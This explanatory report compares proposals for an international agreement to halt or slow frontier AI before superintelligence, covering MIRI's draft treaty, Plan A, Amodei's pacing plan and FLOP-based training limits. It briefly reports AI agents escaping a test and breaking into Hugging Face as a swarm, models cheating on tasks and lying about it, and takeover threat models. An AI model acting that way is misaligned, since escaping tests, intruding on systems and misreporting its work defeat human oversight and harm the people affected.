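# What an International Agreement to Halt or Change AI Projects Before Superintelligence Would Require

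## Why one company or country cannot stop the race alone

An international agreement on superintelligence would be a deal among governments to stop, slow or reshape the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) projects until developers can build such systems safely. No such agreement exists, but several groups have drafted or outlined one. They include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that published a draft treaty in November 2025, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose "Plan A" is a slowdown that the United States and China would each verify. Both proposals start from the claim that a company or country that stops by itself gives up its position and leaves the danger roughly unchanged. How far that claim holds depends on what the competitors believe and how far apart they are.

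### The basic terms

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the MIRI draft, defines superintelligence (ASI) as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". A system that outdid the best people at chemistry, law, persuasion and military planning would qualify, but a program that can only play chess would not, even if it beat every grandmaster. Frontier developers are the companies and state projects that train models at or near the most capable level. In the United States they include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

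Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing it line by line. An automated process runs through enormous amounts of data and adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Running the finished model is called inference, and it happens every time someone asks a chatbot a question. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without repeating the training, so a thief who steals that one file gets most of what the developer paid for.

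Training runs are usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. More computing generally makes a model more capable, but so do better methods. If a new method reaches the same test scores with half the operations, a company can train as though it had twice the chips.

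Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes it as a spectrum in a passage that Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. At one end, models write code that filters training data, as they have for years. At the other, a model builds its successor, which builds its own successor, and no human intervenes or understands what is going on. Amodei thinks AI cannot do that yet but may be able to soon.

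People want to stop the race because of alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and society intend. Nobody can directly set a model's goals, and Scher and colleagues argue that a misaligned superintelligence could permanently disempower humanity and plausibly kill everyone. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. These are opinions, not measurements, but they shape the race because people act on them.

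### Where AI stands in late 2026

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, now do a growing share of AI research. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent eleven weeks examining the effect at Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The size of the speedup is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's assessors found most informative, according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). The estimate still led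 the AI Futures Project to make its forecasts much earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. This means AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of the forecasters had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The forecasters wrote the update quickly and warn of possible modelling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the conclusion.

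### The race as a collective action problem

In a collective action problem, each party does what is best for itself, and all of them end up worse off than they could have been. Scher and colleagues think this describes the developers who fear a catastrophe and race anyway. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has indicated that he takes part because he believes the race would happen without him.

In a simple example, two developers, A and B, each choose whether to stop or race. Both believe a race could end in disaster for everyone, including the winner. The table gives illustrative ranks for the four outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's rank first.

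| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both developers prefer joint restraint to a joint race (4 against 2). But a developer does worst if it stops while the other carries on, because the danger remains and the rival gets the customers, the money and perhaps the power. So A's best move depends on what it expects B to do. A does better to stop if B stops (4 against 3) and to race if B races (2 against 1).

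If the ranks are treated as payoffs and A thinks B will stop with probability *p*, stopping is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Stopping is better for A when *p* is above one half. If being left behind is much worse, say −3 instead of 1, *p* has to be above five sixths. Two developers who would both rather stop can therefore keep racing just because each doubts that the other will stop.

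Game theorists call this an assurance game. Information helps a great deal in it, because anything that lets A see that B has stopped raises *p*. Martin, at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, described the companies' situation in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* as "a kind of prisoner's dilemma" in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. That sounds more like the assurance game in the table above. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so assurance alone would not lead either to stop.

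The strict version applies as soon as one side thinks winning is safe. Suppose B is confident that it can control whatever it builds. B now most prefers to race while A stops (4), and joint restraint comes second (3). B therefore races whatever A does, so proof that A has stopped does not help. A, who is as frightened as before, can predict this and races too. One confident player is enough to leave both with a payoff of 2. To change B's choice, someone must either persuade B that winning is dangerous or impose a penalty for racing that outweighs the prize, and the penalty works only if others can detect that B is racing.

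Real developers fall somewhere between these two cases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes safe development is possible. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* also makes the geopolitical argument, opening with the claim that democracies must lead. But Amodei also wants to slow down and wants the United States to pursue coordination with China on safety, so he does not match B in the example, who is fully confident. Developers also have a financial incentive to race, whatever they believe. When Martin wrote in September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, though OpenAI's Sam Altman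 said safety concerns would delay his company's offering. AI stocks had just fallen on the talk of a slowdown.

Amodei argues that a single company can change how its rivals behave through a "Race to the Top," in which a careful developer attracts staff and customers because it is careful, and rivals copy its practices so as not to lose them. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic committed on its own to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and the White House later advocated similar steps across the industry. But a rival can copy that practice and keep its place in the race, which it can't do if it copies a long stop. Amodei also concedes that the method works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead accelerates the field.

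### How long a lead lasts

If one company or country stops alone, it delays the race by roughly the time its closest competitor needs to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They add that if only the United States and China agreed to stop, without enforcement elsewhere, the next closest actor would also catch up, probably within a couple of years.

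Amodei gave a similar figure in November 2026. He wrote that only a few months usually separate the leading US companies from one another, and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds 6–12 months (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Anthropic had unilaterally delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment. Six weeks is a lot to give up in a race this close, but Lifland's modelling suggests that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continued in the meantime, so the estimate reflects the effect of delaying a training run, not of stopping all research.

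Measurements of the gap with China mostly agree with these figures. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability index, on which Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. In late November 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported a possible lag of up to nine months, with US export controls among the causes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) differs, stating that the gap between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". However, it relies on benchmark scores from 2025 and warns that models are outpacing the tests. Two models can score almost alike on a test that has become too easy for them, even when one is months behind the other.

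Besides China, developers who publish their models' weights for anyone to download are also pursuing the leading US companies. Epoch AI found that the best of these open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. If every closed developer in the United States stopped tomorrow and the others kept to that pace, a model about as good as the best closed ones would be free to download in about four months.

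All these numbers describe a race in which nobody has slowed down. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) object to using them for any other situation, and argue that the important gap is the one that would remain if American companies slowed. They point out that part of China's capability is homegrown and part comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training one model on the answers of another). This suggests that Chinese developers might reach the old American frontier on schedule and then progress more slowly, with no stronger model left to learn from. So six months may be a fair guess for when China would catch up, but too short for when it would pull clearly ahead. Theft could shorten the lead instead. Lifland and colleagues expect that if a US company trains a superhuman AI researcher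 in the near future, China will probably be able to steal the recipe and maybe the weights.

People disagree about whether a lead of six to twelve months, spent entirely on safety, would be enough, mainly because they disagree about how long the safety work takes. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and Lifland reads him as implying that a slowdown inside the United States might achieve this, although Amodei never says so explicitly. Lifland himself thinks that very small risk requires many years of slowdown. If he is right, every estimate of the American lead is far too short, and getting the extra time requires China's consent. If the work takes only months, a careful leader might manage alone, provided that its domestic rivals slow down too.

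### From open letters to bills

The early appeals went to the companies. In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Musk. The companies did not pause. A year later the institute pointed to their vast investments in ever larger systems, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The letter helped push governments to think about AI, but its request to stop faced the problem shown in the table. Bill Gates, who declined to sign, said he did not think that asking one particular group to pause would solve the challenges. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that six months was far too short.

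In 2023, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They asked for no specific measures, so companies had nothing to comply with or refuse, and development continued.

The third statement, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people eventually signed it. Unlike a pause, which companies can carry out themselves, a prohibition requires governments. MIRI's draft treaty, published the next month, describes one way such a prohibition could work. In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence,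 and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one in the US Congress, but no government has yet enacted a ban.

That same month the companies' leaders changed their tone. Amodei (2026) called for slower gains in capability in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Martin recounts that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day. Their alarm followed a summer in which OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The leaders endorsed "pacing", a deliberately slower advance, rather than a stop. Martin traces that preference to a fatalistic belief in the industry that somebody will eventually invent the technology if it can be invented. On this view, an indefinite pause looks impractical and the most anyone can do is slow progress.

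## Choosing between a halt, a slowdown and continued competition

Before governments can negotiate limits or inspections, they have to decide what they want an agreement to achieve. If they want to halt AI development, inspectors mainly have to establish that nobody is training a more capable model. If they want to slow it, inspectors also have to judge how fast everyone is progressing and whether each new method is safe. A government that only wants to stay ahead doesn't need foreign inspectors and would prefer not to admit them.

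Four positions have serious backers, and they differ most plainly in how much extra time they ask for.

| | Extra time sought | What developers may do meanwhile | China's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MIRI agreement** | As long as alignment takes, potentially decades | Run existing models and train small ones | Leads jointly with the US |
| **Plan A** | About ten years | Train slowly, with their methods public | Leads jointly with the US |
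| **Amodei's pacing** | "An extra year or two" | Keep training at a limited rate | Invited, but the first steps don't wait for it |
| **Trump administration** | None | Train freely and police themselves | A rival to stay ahead of |

### A halt until alignment is solved

Scher and colleagues want to stop AI from getting more capable until someone has worked out how to build superintelligence safely. Under their draft agreement, the United States and China lead a coalition that bans large training runs, supervises medium-sized ones and leaves small ones alone. The coalition finds the world's AI chips, gathers them into monitored buildings and checks how they are used. It also restricts research into better algorithms, because otherwise developers could keep improving their models on the chips they already have. Everyone may keep using existing AI. The two powers would offer hesitant states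 security and access to AI infrastructure, and could impose sanctions on those that still refused to join.

The drafters want AI development halted well short of superintelligence, before anyone builds an AI that can automate AI research. They think such an AI might lead to vastly superhuman systems within months or a few years. By late 2026 AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic, so not much of that margin may be left.

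Scher and colleagues think a halt is necessary because alignment is going badly. Developers have not yet solved even the easy versions of the problem. Users can still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and models still cheat on tasks and lie about it despite their developers' efforts. They expect much harder versions to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure, so developers might not get the chance to learn from an accident, as engineers usually do.

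A government could think that AI will probably turn out fine and still want a halt. Many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, and Scher and colleagues consider even that unacceptable. They point out that the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. A government might also want a halt for other reasons, such as the risk of mass unemployment or the danger that AI upsets nuclear deterrence.

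The drafters admit that a halt would give up useful technology and the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They think racing is worse. But the 10% argument only shows that the risk is too high, and a halt is worth these drawbacks only if it reduces that risk. If a halt collapsed after eight years without progress on alignment, it would have postponed the danger without reducing it. The case for a halt therefore depends on how long it can last and what people do with the time.

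### A slow climb to 2040

The AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026 as a scenario called *AI 2040*, and presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Scott Alexander called the plan a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

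The two governments first declare all their computing power, and the rest of the world follows. Everyone then pauses new training runs, probably with inspectors checking that chips only run finished models. After long negotiations, training resumes under "total research transparency", in which companies publish their training code and algorithms, and an international consortium decides which methods are too dangerous to use. The model weights stay secret because a hidden project could use them and anyone who downloads a model can strip out its safeguards. From then on, AI improves mainly because the world builds more chips, and the most capable models do much of the alignment research. People hand over control to the AIs only when they are certain that the AIs are aligned.

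Publishing the research gives companies less reason to chase a breakthrough, because competitors can copy it the next day. It also lets outsiders spot dangers that a company would miss or hide, and makes it harder for any single company or government to build up power in secret. National regulators can see each other's rules and align them without handing the job to a global authority.

The authors prefer a slowdown to a halt because they doubt that a halt would last and because they think some progress helps. Safety researchers learn most from AIs that resemble the dangerous ones. Much of what they learned before 2017, when Google researchers invented the transformer design behind today's language models, would be of little use now. A slowdown also lets developers accept the inefficiency of safer designs, which the authors call a safety tax. They can use a large, inefficient model that reasons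 in readable text, whereas a race would push them towards a smaller one that reasons in numbers nobody can follow.

One author estimates a 95% chance of a great future after ten well-run years of Plan A, 50% after ten years of crude limits on computing, and 20% with no slowdown. These are one person's guesses, but they show how much depends on running the plan well. Suppose a botched Plan A is no better than no slowdown, and the chance of running it well is *q*. The plan then beats crude limits only if 0.95*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) is more than 0.5, so *q* has to be above 40%. If botching it is worse than never trying, with, say, a 5% chance of a great future, *q* has to be above 50%.

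The AI Futures Project is less committed to its own proposal, Plan A, than the name suggests. It also describes a long halt, "Plan S", which it recommends to anyone who expects a deal to last and doubts that more capable AI would help with safety. One author, replying to a critic under the project's announcement, wrote that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

### Pacing without a pause

Amodei thinks that a pause made little sense when people first proposed it in 2023, because nobody knew what to do with the time. The models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Two things changed his mind about slowing down. Since the summer of 2026, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. OpenAI's agents had also attacked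 Hugging Face as a swarm in which individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group. He worries that within 6–12 months a similar swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

His plan of September 2026 has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, as banks sometimes do with their supervisors. The evaluators check that the company keeps its promises and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this by itself.
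2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on how fast unchecked AI may advance. Some of this is legally difficult for competitors to arrange among themselves, so they need their governments' help.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The steps can overlap. In November Amodei added that the United States should keep its export controls on China during the third step. He also proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

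He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The company has sounded more open to a pause, writing in June 2026 that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development (quoted in the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause*, 2026). One can want that option without wanting to use it yet, but someone must first build the mechanisms for a pause, and the MIRI agreement and Plan A describe many of them.

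Critics have raised two main objections to the plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A speed limit that applies equally to everyone would tend to preserve the leader's position, so Karpf's suspicion is reasonable even if Amodei is sincere. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues that risks as large as the ones Amodei describes call for rules that reach beyond one bloc, and proposes a United Nations process on verifying frontier AI. Amodei's third step partly answers this objection, but it is the vaguest of the three.

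### Keeping the lead

If superintelligence gives whoever controls it enormous power, who builds it first matters a great deal. Amodei accepts this, as do many people who want no slowdown at all. A deal with China has to offer China something, and much of what it offers would shrink the American lead. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson points out that under Plan A the American share of the world's AI computing falls from 80% to 35% by 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%. Chinese companies also get the published algorithms. If the deal then collapsed, China would be much better placed to win the race than it is today, and Davidson thinks a decisive Chinese victory would probably produce a single global dictator. He still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship.

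President Trump has made the argument more bluntly, saying in September 2026 that the country "is not going to be putting on brakes" and comparing warnings about AI to "hoaxes" such as global warming, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He also ruled out working with China on the technology, saying "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He does not object to all contact, since he had just agreed with President Xi to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But at a summit in Shenzhen in November, he again opposed global rules while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

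At home, Trump's administration relies on the companies to police themselves. The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September, calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including checks by outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also signed, but called the accord only "a start". It mentions possible future laws but not what would trigger them.

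Self-policing is easier to defend if the danger is smaller than its critics think. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, disputes that recursive self-improvement will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. If it is right, a slowdown would sacrifice years of benefits to prevent something that was never going to happen. If it is wrong, a US lead doesn't help much, because a misaligned superintelligence built in California is about as dangerous as one built in Beijing. A lead protects people from misalignment only if the leader eventually uses the extra time to work on safety, and Trump has spoken only of keeping the lead.

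### How many years, and where they would come from

Amodei's year or two is longer than the American lead, which he puts at rarely more than 6–12 months. Slowing down instead of stopping doesn't remove this limit. Suppose the lead is nine months, and American companies drop to half speed while Chinese ones carry on as before. China draws level after 18 months. By then the American companies have made nine months' progress, so they have been delayed by nine months. The delay when China draws level would be the same if they dropped to a quarter of their old speed or stopped completely.

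American developers gain more time if China slows down as well, which it might do without any agreement if its developers depend partly on copying American models. If Chinese developers work at three-quarters speed and American ones at half speed, China takes three years to catch up, and the slowdown delays American progress by 18 months. That is within Amodei's range, and export controls fit his plan so well because slowing China lengthens the delay. No plausible assumptions in this calculation give a delay of a decade, so if alignment needs ten years or more, a long enough slowdown would require China's consent.

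Nobody can measure how long it will take to solve alignment. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of study before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, and calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. That is plausible if a superintelligence will fail in ways that resemble the failures of current models, but Scher and colleagues think the worst failures won't show up in advance. A supporter of the MIRI agreement could use Amodei's own comparison to reply that today's models are still the bacteria. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggests that people may be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon.

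People disagree about how many years a pause or slowdown would need to last partly because they disagree about whether humans or AIs will do the alignment research. One Plan A author thinks that solving alignment well enough might take hundreds or even thousands of years of research at human speed, but that large numbers of fast, capable AIs could do it far sooner. He therefore thinks a good five-year slowdown could reduce the risk more than a ten-year pause at a low level of AI capability would.

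The steps that AI can't speed up limit how much faster research can go. An experiment that has to run for a week still takes a week, however many AIs work on the project. Suppose AI does 90% of the work 100 times faster and the other 10% goes at the old speed. The whole job then takes 0.9/100 + 0.1 = 0.109 of the original time, so it goes about nine times faster. At that rate, a ten-year slowdown allows roughly 90 years of research at the old speed, which is enough if alignment needs 50 years but far too little if it needs 1,000.

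An AI good enough to do alignment research can probably do capabilities research too, which is why the MIRI agreement would forbid anyone to build it. Plan A depends on a period in which AI is capable enough to help but not yet capable enough to take over. In its scenario without a deal, AI goes from outperforming top human experts to superintelligence in only two months, which the consortium would have to extend to years. A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* doubts that anyone could, and expects that with millions of expert-level AIs at work, superintelligence would arrive within just a few years whatever the plan. Plan A's answer is that regulators would deliberately hold back better algorithms. This makes the regulators the weakest point of the plan, because they would have to recognise a dangerous method before anyone used it.

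If the AIs can't do the work, people would need another way to use the decades of a long halt. Another commenter suggested using the time to make people smarter, through genetic or other means, and leaving the problem to wiser successors. One of the plan's authors replied that raising intelligence across the whole population would almost certainly take more than 30 years, and that a few enhanced geniuses might just race faster.

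### Whether a long halt would last

Plan A expects any deal to end eventually, citing the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which fell apart after about thirty years. One author estimates a 50% chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within its first ten years. If that risk were constant, it would be about 7% a year. A two-year deal would then have an 87% chance of surviving, and a thirty-year deal would have a 12.5% chance.

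At those odds, a halt seems unlikely to last for decades, but the risk could change over time. A treaty might become more stable as inspectors gain experience and industries adjust, or weaker as chips become cheaper and memories of the original scare fade. The START example is less discouraging than the paper implies, since thirty years would be enough for many versions of the MIRI plan.

Secret projects threaten both plans. The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that a competent covert Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power, and one author estimates a roughly 20% overall risk that a covert project overtakes Plan A or is on course to. Publishing the algorithms increases this risk. He estimates that hidden projects could use about 38% of all progress under total research transparency, against 7% if companies kept their methods secret. Growth in the world's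 chip stock also matters, because after a hundredfold increase, 0.5% of the stock would equal half of what existed at the start.

A halt is also vulnerable to cheating. A project that breaks a complete ban needs only modest progress to overtake everyone else, and it has more years to make that progress. Scher and colleagues try to limit it by restricting research. But if somebody will eventually find a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware, a long halt only postpones the problem unless alignment is solved first.

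### The "dry tinder" problem

Davidson's main objection to Plan A, in the Forethought essay, is that if the deal collapsed, everyone would go back to racing with far more computing power than they had before it. The plan holds back software from about 2030 while the world keeps building chips. He compares this to halting a fire outside a city and then building huge structures out of dry wood to study it.

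The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing makes a runaway burst of recursive self-improvement about five times faster. In Plan A, total computing grows roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If Plan A collapsed in 2033, the burst would therefore be about 25 times faster (5² = 25), and a year's progress would take about two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the burst would be about 600 times faster (5⁴ = 625), and the same progress would take less than a day. Companies would also have a public library of banned algorithms that they could use immediately. With that much at stake, a government that merely suspected its rival of cheating would be tempted to cheat first.

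The last figures are probably too high. A commenter under *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that some research steps take time however much computing power is available, so nobody could fit a year's progress into a day. But the same bottleneck limits automated alignment research, so anyone who cites it to dismiss the dry tinder problem also has to expect less from the AIs that Plan A relies on for safety work.

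The authors knew about the problem, which Davidson had raised in comments on their draft. They reply that AI has to improve somehow during the slowdown, and that governments can guard chips more easily than algorithms, which leak. Their remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction". America would build its new data centres in Mongolia, where it couldn't defend them from China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal ended, each side would destroy its own machines rather than let the other capture them. Both would then fall back on smaller stocks of chips, in roughly the same proportions as before the deal. The authors deliberately put the sites next to the rival because data centres that their owners could defend might become something to fight over.

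Davidson doubts that this would work, mostly because he doubts that anyone would go through with it. Nuclear deterrence holds because each side fears being struck back. If America cheated, the same fear would stop China from destroying American data centres, and America would get away with it. China would also lose more than America. Its computing power would drop from about half the American level to a tenth, since the stores reflect the old balance. And destroying the data centres isn't enough if the cheat can quickly build new ones, so the chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them would have to be destroyed too. By 2040 that could mean destroying most of the physical economy. A president who hesitated for a few days over such an order might be too late.

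He proposes reversing Plan A by limiting chips and letting software improve slowly. This leaves less hardware that could fuel a sudden advance, but algorithms leak more easily and the resulting models may be harder to understand. He is unsure which approach is safer overall, but argues for starting with software because it is easy to add chips later and very hard to persuade anyone to destroy them. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement favours a similar variant, and thinks that heavy limits on computing could by themselves provide 15–30 more years in many cases.

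The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Larsen accepts that building more data centres makes sense only if fast scaling has large benefits, verification is reliable and the destruction would actually be carried out. They differ over how likely these conditions are to hold, and over how dangerous the world would be without a deal. If a race would almost certainly kill everyone, a faster race can't be much worse, so the extra chips hardly matter. If the danger is nearer 10%, a failed Plan A could leave people considerably worse off than no plan. The MIRI agreement would monitor chips from the start, but some would still accumulate unless it also limited global production.

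### What delay costs

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. On this view, every year of delay means that some people die whom AI could have saved, though nobody will ever be able to identify them.

How long a delay is worth accepting depends on the size of the risk, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths as soon as it arrived, which is a generous assumption, each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths. A 10% chance of AI killing all eight billion people alive amounts to 800 million deaths on average, about as many as 27 years of delay would cause. By this measure, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by about four percentage points, and Amodei's extra year or two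 is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by less than one point. A thirty-year halt would cause more deaths than it prevented, even if it eliminated a 10% risk.

The sum counts against the MIRI agreement, but it includes only people alive today. Anyone who also gives weight to the generations that extinction would prevent will accept a far longer delay for a far smaller reduction in risk. The sum also assumes that a delay loses all the benefits, but each of the plans would keep some. The MIRI agreement would keep existing AI in use. Under Plan A the economy would still roughly double every year, according to Rodriguez and Cox, who made a video about the scenario, so most people would hardly notice the slowdown. A halt would sacrifice more in later years, when medicine could have used models that nobody was allowed to train.

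## Setting limits on computing power and research

Governments that want to halt or slow AI need a rule that inspectors can apply before anyone has built something dangerous. A ban on superintelligence is not enough because nobody can safely test whether an AI meets the legal definition proposed by Scher and colleagues, which is the ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Their draft, the MIRI agreement, therefore also limits training, and presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A company that did so would be in breach even if it only wanted to make a better spreadsheet assistant.

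The draft sets these limits in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training, whereas a developer can calculate the FLOP in advance. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) gives two more reasons why this measure has suited regulators. Large runs need scarce chips and energy, which governments can track, and the size of a run has roughly predicted the model's capabilities. Numerical limits also leave less to argue about. For example, a 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons instead of banning "large" ones.

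### The tiers and the 16-chip rule

The table gives the draft's rules, with the time that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need to reach each limit.

| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Illegal | More than two years |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10²³ FLOP | Illegal | More than ten weeks |

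A developer planning a run in the middle tier would have to show the agreement's technical body all its code and training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, after checking that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it saw something alarming. It could also make exceptions, even above 10²⁴, for things like self-driving cars and medical technology.

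These limits are low by today's standards. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴, so training any of them again would be illegal. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, GPT-4 was the first model above 10²⁵, and about 30 models had passed that mark by 2025. The drafters chose a number slightly below the computing power used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, to leave a margin for error.

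The draft would let people keep using models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 50 and 100 such models existed by mid-2025, and nobody can withdraw the ones whose weights are free to download. To limit how much anyone may improve these models, the draft sets a lower cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training.

Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many, though a well-funded university lab might. The rule would limit how fast an unmonitored group could compute, which would increase the time it needed to break the training limits.

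An H100 is specified to perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so sixteen of them can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At that rate, 10²² operations take about 630,000 seconds, or a week, and 10²⁴ take a hundred times as long. These are peak speeds, and chips in real training runs spend much of their time waiting for data. A developer who used 16-bit numbers at 40% of the peak would need 18 days for 10²² operations and five years for 10²⁴. But an H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and the draft counts those operations in full, so a developer who achieved half the 8-bit peak would still perform about 989 trillion operations a second on each chip.

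Sixteen chips are therefore far too few to build a new frontier model. Training even DeepSeek-R1 on them would take eight years. Improving an existing model is much easier, since a hidden group could reach the 10²³ cap in ten weeks, and further training can improve a model a lot. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months all its gains came from what it did to that model afterwards. OpenAI also used more and more computing power for this, so a small group couldn't simply copy it. But how far a hidden group could get will depend heavily on the strongest model that anyone can download when an agreement starts.

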